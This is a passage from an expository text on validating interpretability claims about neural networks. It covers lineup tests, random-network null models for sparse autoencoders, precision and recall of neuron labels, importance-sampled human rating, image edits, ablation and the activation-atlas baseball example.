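The first subtraction removes the case where nobody picks the real plot, and the second removes the case where exactly one person does. The result, 0.023, is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single map. If the researcher ran one lineup for each of 40 regions, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.00125, and at least three of the five viewers would have to pick the real plot to meet it. The probability of that happening by chance is 0.0012.

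These calculations assume that viewers choose independently, but people who see the same lineup don't. If one of the 19 null maps happens to look striking, it will attract several viewers. If all the null maps happen to look dull, several viewers may pick the real one for a trivial reason. Suppose the same three maps stand out to all five viewers, and their votes split two, two and one. If the real map contains no special pattern, it is equally likely to be any of the 20, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of being one of the maps with two votes. That is 10 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent calculated by assuming independence.

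A safer calculation counts the maps that received at least as many votes as the real one, including the real one, and divides by 20. This allows for viewers influencing or resembling one another, but the result for one lineup can't fall below 0.05, even if all five viewers agree. Stronger evidence requires several lineups with fresh null maps. Giving each viewer a different set removes much of the dependence between their choices, but five viewers then require 95 null maps. Some dependence remains because they all see the same real map, and its chance irregularities may attract everyone's attention.

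Viewers must not have seen the real map before, so its makers can't take part and each viewer can judge it only once. The choice of null data matters even more, because if the null maps have smoother edges or fewer outliers than the real one, viewers may pick the real map for those reasons and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the clusters are real. Researchers should therefore ask viewers why they chose a map. When viewers fail to find the real map, the pattern may be absent or too subtle to see at that size.

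### What looks meaningful in an untrained network

The null plots in a lineup are one kind of *null model*, a network or dataset known to lack the structure in question. For claims about what a network has learned, an obvious null model is the same kind of network with random weights. If readers find convincing features there too, finding them in the trained network isn't evidence of learning. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that heatmaps can fail such a test, remaining visually plausible after the network's weights are randomised.

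Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. An AI system described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the right words had been highlighted in new texts. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model random numbers that changed every time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

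Most of the random-network features in the published examples respond to a single word or part of a word, such as "papers", "trainers" or "Fest". A random network can produce such features because the same word always enters it as the same list of numbers, and a fixed random calculation can keep different words distinct. The features are real regularities, but they can arise without training. Heap and colleagues think the random calculation may preserve structure in the text or add its own, but they don't settle which matters more.

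The AI system's descriptions show how easily a reader can make such a feature sound profound by stretching a narrow pattern into an abstract concept. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the system described it as "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another responded to "Christian" in "Hans Christian Andersen", and its description mentioned religion and technology.

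Heap and colleagues found a difference that didn't show up in the scores. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, using the *entropy* −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activation on word i. A feature active on one word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and good descriptions. In the random models, features that responded to many words tended to have poor descriptions. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

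Other comparisons have given different results. As Heap and colleagues report, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that similar scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap for their smallest model. Whether a random network looks meaningful therefore depends on its size and the data, and a result about words may not apply to photographs. The untrained ResNet-50 mentioned earlier had units that seemed to respond to colour, which suggests that images have simple regularities of their own.

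Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder but kept the language model trained. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature its direction. The researchers fixed the encoder's weights at random values in one baseline and the decoder's in another. In the mildest baseline, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

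An AI system described 200 features from each version, then used each description to sort 100 texts by whether they activated the feature, which half of them did. For one design, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, and that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

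The comparison is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves 36 per cent of its squared length free to adapt. The soft-frozen baseline's encoder could also learn freely, so training still decided which texts would activate each feature and therefore which texts a reader sees. Only the baseline with a random encoder fixes the activation patterns in advance. It did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. But some of its best features had convincing descriptions, so a few selected examples could make any of these autoencoders look successful. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

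A comparison with random networks can also produce a p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network does as well, p is 2/21, or 0.095. The paper applies this to BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier could use the activations in each layer to predict whether a film review was positive much better than by guessing. But no layer did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. The middle layers did do significantly better at predicting parts of speech. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already present in the words.

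The same approach works for collages. Suppose readers see 100 panels from a trained network mixed with 100 from a random one, without knowing which is which, and name a common theme in 70 of the trained network's panels and 30 of the random network's. If they would also find a theme by chance in 30 per cent of the trained network's meaningless panels, about (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 57 per cent of its panels show something that training added. Panels of nine random photographs would instead measure how often readers see a theme where there is none. A random network may respond consistently to colour, so "blue things" could be a correct reading of one of its panels even though the network never learned it.

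The computing time needed depends on the null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffling labels or randomising one part of a network requires no retraining. Training sparse autoencoders takes longer, about 12 hours each on one high-end processor for Korznikov and colleagues, so 20 null versions would take ten days. Before naming a feature, it is also worth retraining the autoencoder on the real network to see whether the feature reappears. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, a language model, and changed only the random starting point. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared. A feature that disappears may still describe something real, but a researcher shouldn't present it as one of the network's basic concepts. A feature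 that reappears isn't necessarily important either, since one for "Fest" might well come back every time.

Beating a null model shows that a pattern is more than an accident, but the reader may still have misnamed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than missing statistical corrections, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. If a unit separates dogs from other photographs better than any unit in 20 random networks, the result fits both "snouts" and "fur" as labels. Testing more random networks won't help to choose between them, but images that show a snout without fur, or fur without a snout, can.

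## Checking a reading on more images and by intervention

The panel of images used to label a feature rarely includes photographs that would show whether the feature responds to snouts or to fur. It holds nine images, or sometimes 60, with the most extreme activations in a collection that may contain a million. To check the label, a researcher has to look at images with ordinary activations, and then alter images or the network itself to test cause and effect.

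### Why the strongest activations mislead

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) compared a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, with one trained on the objects in ImageNet. Crowd workers saw the 60 images that most activated a unit, reduced to the regions that mattered. They named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The share that did fit is the unit's *precision*. One unit in the scene network, for example, scored 84 per cent for lamps. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the scene network had learned to detect objects without being taught to.

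Precision at the top takes no account of the lamps that the unit missed. Suppose the same unit sees 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show a lamp. Its top 60 still include 50 lamps. At a lower threshold, 300 lamps and 1,980 other photographs pass, which gives these scores:

- *Recall*, the share of lamp photographs that pass, is 300/1,000 = 0.30.
- *Specificity*, the share of other photographs that stay below the threshold, is 97,020/99,000 = 0.98.
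- *Informedness*, which is recall + specificity − 1, is 0.28. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that passes the same share of lamps as of everything else scores 0.
- Precision at this threshold is 300/2,280, or 13 per cent.

A specificity of 0.98 means that 2 per cent of the other photographs pass. Because these outnumber lamps by 99 to 1, that is more than six times the number of lamps that pass. Anyone who used this unit to find lamps would also miss 70 per cent of them.

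### Are there object detectors?

Gale and colleagues found units like this in AlexNet. They recorded activations for the roughly 720,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and used class labels in place of human judgements. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 photographs showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the collection contained 1,241 monarch photographs, so the top 60 included only 5 per cent of them, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all.

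The unit's highest informedness for monarchs was 0.82, at a much lower threshold. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the photographs above that threshold showed something else, but the share calculated from their other figures is at most about 98.7 per cent. Recall can't exceed 94 per cent, because 72 monarchs had an activation of zero. With informedness at 0.82, at most 12 per cent of the other photographs can then have been above the threshold. At those limits, about 88,000 other photographs and about 1,170 monarchs would be above it.

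Most of this imbalance comes from the rarity of monarchs, which make up about 1 in 580 of the photographs. If half the photographs were of monarchs, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 89 per cent. Precision therefore depends on the dataset as well as the unit, so a researcher who reports it should also say how common the concept was.

Another popular score, class-conditional mean activity selectivity, compares averages. It is (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class and μ₂ its average on everything else. Suppose the unit's activation averages 10 on lamps, and is 0 on 95 per cent of other photographs and 10 on the remaining 5 per cent. Then μ₂ is 0.5 and the selectivity is 9.5/10.5 = 0.90, even though 4,950 of the 99,000 other photographs activate the unit as strongly as an average lamp. In AlexNet's second fully connected layer,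 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

The strictest measure counts how many members of a class activate the unit more than every photograph from outside it. The best unit managed 8 per cent. Gale and colleagues also examined three units from newer networks that Network Dissection had rated highest for "bus". Buses activated them more than other things did on average, but none reached 75 per cent precision. (ImageNet divides buses into three classes, which may have lowered their scores.)

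Their conclusion that hidden units are poor object detectors depends on how selective a unit must be to count as a detector, which they concede is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a detector should respond to most images of the class, and most of the images it responds to should belong to the class. The lamp unit meets neither condition at the threshold in the example.

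One defense of the units is that a feature needn't match a whole object class. If the monarch unit detects an orange and black pattern, it should respond to a tiger lily and not to a monarch with its wings closed, but scoring it against the class labels would count the first as a false alarm and the second as a miss. Gale and colleagues partly accept this defense. They think the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. Their measurements therefore refute the label "monarch detector" without showing that the unit has no clear meaning. A researcher who prefers the label "orange and black pattern" has to measure its precision and recall too.

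### Choosing a score that punishes wrong labels

A good score should fall when a label is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a unit that responds to pets. Given images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that are active | Intersection over union |
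|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column of scores is what Zhou and colleagues measured, and it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". The second can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". *Intersection over union* divides the number of images that are both active and fit the label by the number that are active, fit the label, or both. Only the correct label gets full marks. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column recall and the second precision, the reverse of the usage here, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

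They turned this idea into two sanity checks. The *missing labels test* removes the concept label from a random half of the images that have it, as if the label were too narrow. The *extra labels test* makes it too broad by adding images that don't show the concept. A reliable score should drop both times. Applying the tests to the lamp unit, with 1,000 wrong labels added at random in the second, gives:

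| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 13.2% | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| Recall | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| Informedness | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.140 |
| F1 | 0.183 | 0.108 | 0.150 |

Precision rises when the label becomes too broad, and recall stays the same when it becomes too narrow. Informedness, which Gale and colleagues recommend, hardly changes in the missing labels test either, because a rare concept contributes little to specificity. The *F1 score*, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), falls in both cases.

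Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores this way, and only F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve passed. The methods that failed included rating only the top images, comparing average activations, and scoring a mixture of top and random images. The researchers describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Labeling a random half of the lamps is also an artificial way to make a label too narrow, since real mistakes are systematic, such as writing "desk lamp" for a unit that responds to all lamps.

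### Other datasets and the rest of the range

Even a good score applies only to the images used to measure it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), describes a similar problem in a language model. The texts that most activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share a simple concept, but the pattern changed when the researchers took the texts from another dataset. They recommend using several datasets and distinguishing concepts that hold within one dataset from those that hold everywhere. The "Brazil" feature is an example with images, since the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

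A mixed dataset makes the mistake less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counts how many of the collections in a large body of text supplied each neuron's strongest examples, and finds at least two for every neuron. The same count is easy to make for photographs. Zhou and colleagues ran their object network and scene network on a roughly equal mixture of object and scene photographs. In a late layer, object photographs made up 78 of the 100 most activating images for the object network and 24 for the scene network. A panel drawn only from object photographs would have left out most of the scene network's top images.

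To sample across a feature's range, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside photographs that nobody used to write the label, preferably from more than one source.
2. Record the feature's activation on each photograph, and divide the photographs into bands from the strongest activations to the weakest, including zero.
3. Draw the same number at random from each band and shuffle them.
4. Ask people who can't see the activations whether each photograph fits the label.
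5. Multiply the share that fits in each band by the size of the band, and calculate precision and recall from the totals.

The last step matters because the bands differ so much in size. Here is an invented result for "dog snouts" with 50,000 photographs:

| Band | Photographs | Sampled | Snouts found | Estimated snouts in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 500 | 50 | 45 | 450 |
| Next 9% | 4,500 | 50 | 20 | 1,800 |
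| Remaining 90% | 45,000 | 50 | 1 | 900 |

The top band has a precision of 90 per cent but contains only 450 of an estimated 3,150 snouts, a recall of 14 per cent. The top two bands together have a precision of 45 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent. This recall estimate is uncertain because the one snout sampled from the lowest band stands for 900 photographs. If the sample had included none, the estimated recall of the top two bands would have been 100 per cent, and if it had included three, 45 per cent. Estimating recall for a rare concept can require thousands of judgements, far more than estimating precision.

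### Making a full check affordable

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues addressed this cost in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), which they revised for the CVPR conference as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). They wanted to measure the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Three judgements per photograph, at $0.004 each, would cost $600 for a single label.

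They use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of photographs people have to judge. The correlation is an average of products a × c, where a is how far a photograph's activation lies from the mean, in standard deviations, and c is the same for the presence of the concept. Photographs with a large product affect the result most, so the program draws them more often. Because c is unknown until people have judged the photographs, the program uses a guess from SigLIP. To correct for the uneven draw, it gives less weight to photographs that were more likely to be picked. A photograph that was 20 times as likely to be picked as under a uniform draw gets a twentieth of the normal weight. In the 2026 version, a fifth of the draws are uniform, so no photograph can get more than five times the normal weight.

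Wrong guesses by SigLIP make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. With 180 photographs, the typical error was 9 per cent of the true correlation for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, compared with 68 per cent for uniform sampling. For concepts on which SigLIP did little better than chance, both methods had a typical error of 27 per cent. The method therefore helps least with the unusual concepts that a person might most want to check.

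Raters also make mistakes, at a rate of about 23 per cent in the 2026 validation study. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 photographs, a rater with this error rate will correctly mark about 8 of those 10 and wrongly mark about 228 of the others. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is 5 per cent, two "yes" answers and one "no" multiply the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and raise the probability to only 15 per cent, although a majority vote would treat the concept as present. Even three "yes" answers raise it to only 66 per cent. The researchers can also take the prior for each photograph from SigLIP. If that prior is 50 per cent, two "yes" answers and one "no" raise the probability to 77 per cent.

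The 2025 version estimated that sampling cut costs by a factor of about 30 and that combining ratings cut them by a further factor of 5. Together, these would reduce the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs from $108,000 to $720. The 2026 version revised the factors to about 13 and 3, with the cost falling from about $90,000 to $2,160. In both versions, the higher figure is an estimate of what simpler methods would have cost for the same accuracy. The 2025 validation used five neurons with clear concepts and measured a rater error of only 13 per cent. The later validation used ten neurons and found raters much less reliable, so the main study needed 180 photographs and three raters per label instead of 90 photographs and two raters. Even with these increases, the expected error rose from 12–16 per cent of the correlation to 20–25 per cent.

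The study compared five automatic ways of labelling 100 random neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Linear Explanations did best in both versions. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but in this comparison it had to name one concept. The researchers suggest it did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two methods based on large language models, MAIA and DnD, did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to labels that fit the top images too closely and to uneven quality.

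Linear Explanations ranked first, but the size of its lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, is less certain. With the SigLIP prior, its average correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.15 for CLIP-Dissect. But Linear Explanations had learned its labels from SigLIP, so a prior from the same model may favour it. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that with one fixed prior for all photographs, the lead isn't statistically significant for either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43). Linear Explanations also came first by majority vote, and its labels were the best at finding neurons that could classify new categories, though sometimes only narrowly. Two of the researchers had developed both leading methods.

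More important for anyone who relies on such labels, even the best correlations were only about 0.2. The lamp unit, which misses 70 per cent of lamps, has a correlation of 0.19 with the presence of a lamp if we count its activation only as above or below the threshold. A typical label from the best method therefore describes its neuron about as well as "lamp" describes that unit. Noisy ratings lower these correlations, and a single yes-or-no concept can't account for every difference in activation. Allowing Linear Explanations several concepts per neuron raised its score from 0.24 to 0.38 for ResNet-50, in an automatic test that used SigLIP instead of people. Sparse autoencoder features, which the study didn't include, may suit short labels better than neurons do.

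*Beyond Top Activations* recommends this automatic scoring for small budgets. It was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per neuron with a fixed prior, or 100 with a SigLIP prior. Above 1,000 judgements, people alone did best. These thresholds come from concepts with ImageNet class names, which SigLIP recognises well, so they may overstate how well automatic scoring works for a feature such as the space between two objects.

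### Making new images from the label

A researcher can use a program to generate images that fit a label instead of searching for photographs that do. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the last step of an automatic method. The method first selects units whose 99th-percentile activation is far above their median, because the others may have no clear function. For each unit, it crops the 20 most activating images to the important region and sorts the crops into groups. CLIP then proposes two concepts for each group from a fixed list. Finally, an image generator draws pictures of each concept, and the program measures the *activation rate*, which reflects how reliably these pictures activate the unit strongly.

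For one unit in ResNet-18, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both looked like plausible labels based on the top images. On a few generated images, the activation rate was 0.26 for the beard label and 0.98 for the coat label, so the method rejected the beard label.

On ResNet-50, concepts from the full method had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of concepts. The full method has an advantage in this comparison because it discards concepts with low activation rates before averaging. If a unit has two candidates with rates of 90 and 30 per cent, dropping the second raises the average from 60 to 90 per cent without improving how the method finds candidates. On output units, where the right class is known, the two methods scored nearly the same. The results support adding the verification step to any labelling method,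 but they don't show that this method proposes better labels.

A high activation rate also doesn't show that a unit responds only to what its label names. Generated pictures of dogs would activate the pet unit every time, so "dog" would pass although it is too narrow. The rating of top images by Zhou and colleagues can instead pass labels that are too broad, so the two tests complement each other. Both could still miss the mistake about the snout. An image generator asked for a dog's snout will probably draw the fur around it, and a unit that responds to fur will then pass as a snout detector.

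### Editing the image

To tell whether a unit responds to snouts or fur, a researcher has to change one and leave the other alone. Zhou and colleagues automated a simple version of this by covering each top image with an 11-pixel-wide patch at about 5,000 positions and recording how much the activation changed at each. The resulting map shows which parts of the image the unit depends on. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, a unit could in principle respond to an area 195 pixels wide, but the area that mattered averaged only 72 pixels. These maps narrow down the location, but if that location includes both snout and fur, it may still be unclear which one the unit responds to.

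Covering part of an image adds a new object, the patch, which can affect the activation. In the dog example, covering the snout lowered the activation by 0.9. If a patch of the same size on the lawn lowers it by 0.4, nearly half of the 0.9 drop has nothing to do with the snout. An effect of 0.4 is too small to explain the drop of 7.0 from covering the fur.

Removing a part tests whether a unit needs it in one photograph, and adding the part tests whether it is enough to activate the unit. If pasting a patch of fur into a picture of an empty room raised the activation from 0.5 to 7.5, that would show that fur is enough without a dog. A part can also be needed but not enough. If a unit needs both fur and an eye, it will stop responding when either is removed, but fur alone won't activate it. Testing all four combinations of the two parts reveals this, while removing one part at a time would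 make each look like the whole cause. These tests measure such effects directly, whereas the 2021 occlusion task tested whether people could predict them from a panel.

### Removing or amplifying the feature

Editing an image shows what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the network's output. *Beyond Top Activations* separates *input-based* explanations, which describe the images that activate a unit, from *output-based* ones, which describe the unit's effect on the output. Testing an output-based explanation requires changing the unit's activation directly.

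For a single unit, researchers usually set the activation to zero, which is called *ablation*. For a sparse autoencoder feature with activation z and direction v, they replace the layer's activations h with h − zv to remove it, or with h + kv to amplify it. Suppose z is 4, and each unit of v adds 0.5 to the network's score for "dog". Removing the feature lowers the score by 2, and tripling its activation raises the score by 4. This arithmetic holds only if the rest of the calculation is linear. With more layers in between, the researcher has to run the altered network to measure the effect. Large changes may also put the layer in a state that no photograph produces, so a large effect from strong amplification is weak evidence of what the feature does on ordinary images.

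The effect of removing a unit depends on which outputs the researcher looks at. Gale and colleagues cite work by Morcos and colleagues in which highly selective units weren't especially important for a network's performance, and a later study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm the matching categories more than others. Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is an average across categories. If a network has 1,000 equally common categories and losing a unit lowers its accuracy only on monarchs, from 80 to 60 per cent, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points.

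Ablation can't confirm that a unit has been named correctly. Removing a fur unit may lower the score for "dog" just as much as removing a snout unit would. Ablation can show that the unit affects the "dog" score, but researchers then need edited images to find out which feature of dogs it responds to.

### The whale and the baseball

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the best-known attempt to test a reading of a map by changing an image. Carter and colleagues arranged features by which of two similar classes they supported more. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", a feature on the shark side resembled both baseball stitching and a shark's teeth. They therefore expected that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would change the network's top answer to "great white shark". A small baseball had this effect, but as they enlarged it,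 the answer became "baseball".

Carter and colleagues made two similar predictions. A shiny metallic feature that strongly supported "steam locomotive" appeared on the "scuba diver" side of a comparison with "snorkel", presumably because it also responds to air tanks. Adding something resembling this feature to a snorkelling photograph moved the model's answer towards "scuba diver". Noodles appeared on the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan", but closer to the middle. Adding noodles to a frying pan had a weaker effect, which fits the noodles' position in the comparison, although Carter and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the result.

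Results on single photographs prove little, so the researchers tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the predicted class in about two out of five cases. When the researchers chose the best of four corners and the most effective size for each photograph, the rate rose to about one in two. If each corner had given an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the patch would have worked in at least one corner on 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87 per cent of photographs. The much smaller rise suggests that the patch changes the answer easily for some photographs but not for others, wherever it is placed.

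Carter and colleagues describe the ten patches as samples and acknowledge that many comparisons reveal no such patch and that some features have no effect. They don't report how many ideas they tried and dropped. If the ten were the best of 20 and the other ten never worked, the success rate for predictions from the map would be one in five. They also tested only one network, using photographs from its training set.

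A patch might change the network's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark" simply by hiding part of the whale, since "great white shark" could easily be the second-ranked label for the original image. The researchers therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise covering the same area. This comparison controls for the effect of hiding part of the whale, but it doesn't test whether another real object, such as an orange, would have worked as well as a baseball.

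Changing a classifier's answer isn't difficult, and Carter and colleagues note that patches optimised by a computer do it far more reliably than the baseball does. The baseball is impressive because people predicted an unlikely object and a specific wrong answer from looking at the map. Its success is good evidence that something about a baseball supports "great white shark" in this network, but weaker evidence for the explanation about stitching and teeth, since the baseball is also round, white and out of place in the sea.

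Two further tests would check that explanation. The first is to paste in a baseball with its stitching painted out, which should no longer raise the shark's score above the whale's. The second is to add the ordinary baseball but hold the suspected feature inside the network at the activation it had without the ball. Suppose the shark's score is 2 below the whale's in the original photograph and 1 above it with the baseball, a change of 3. If holding the feature fixed leaves the shark's score 1.8 below the whale's, the feature accounts for 2.8 of those 3 points, or 93 per cent. If the shark's score is still nearly 1 above, the baseball changes the scores in some other way, and the reading of the map was wrong even though its prediction came true.
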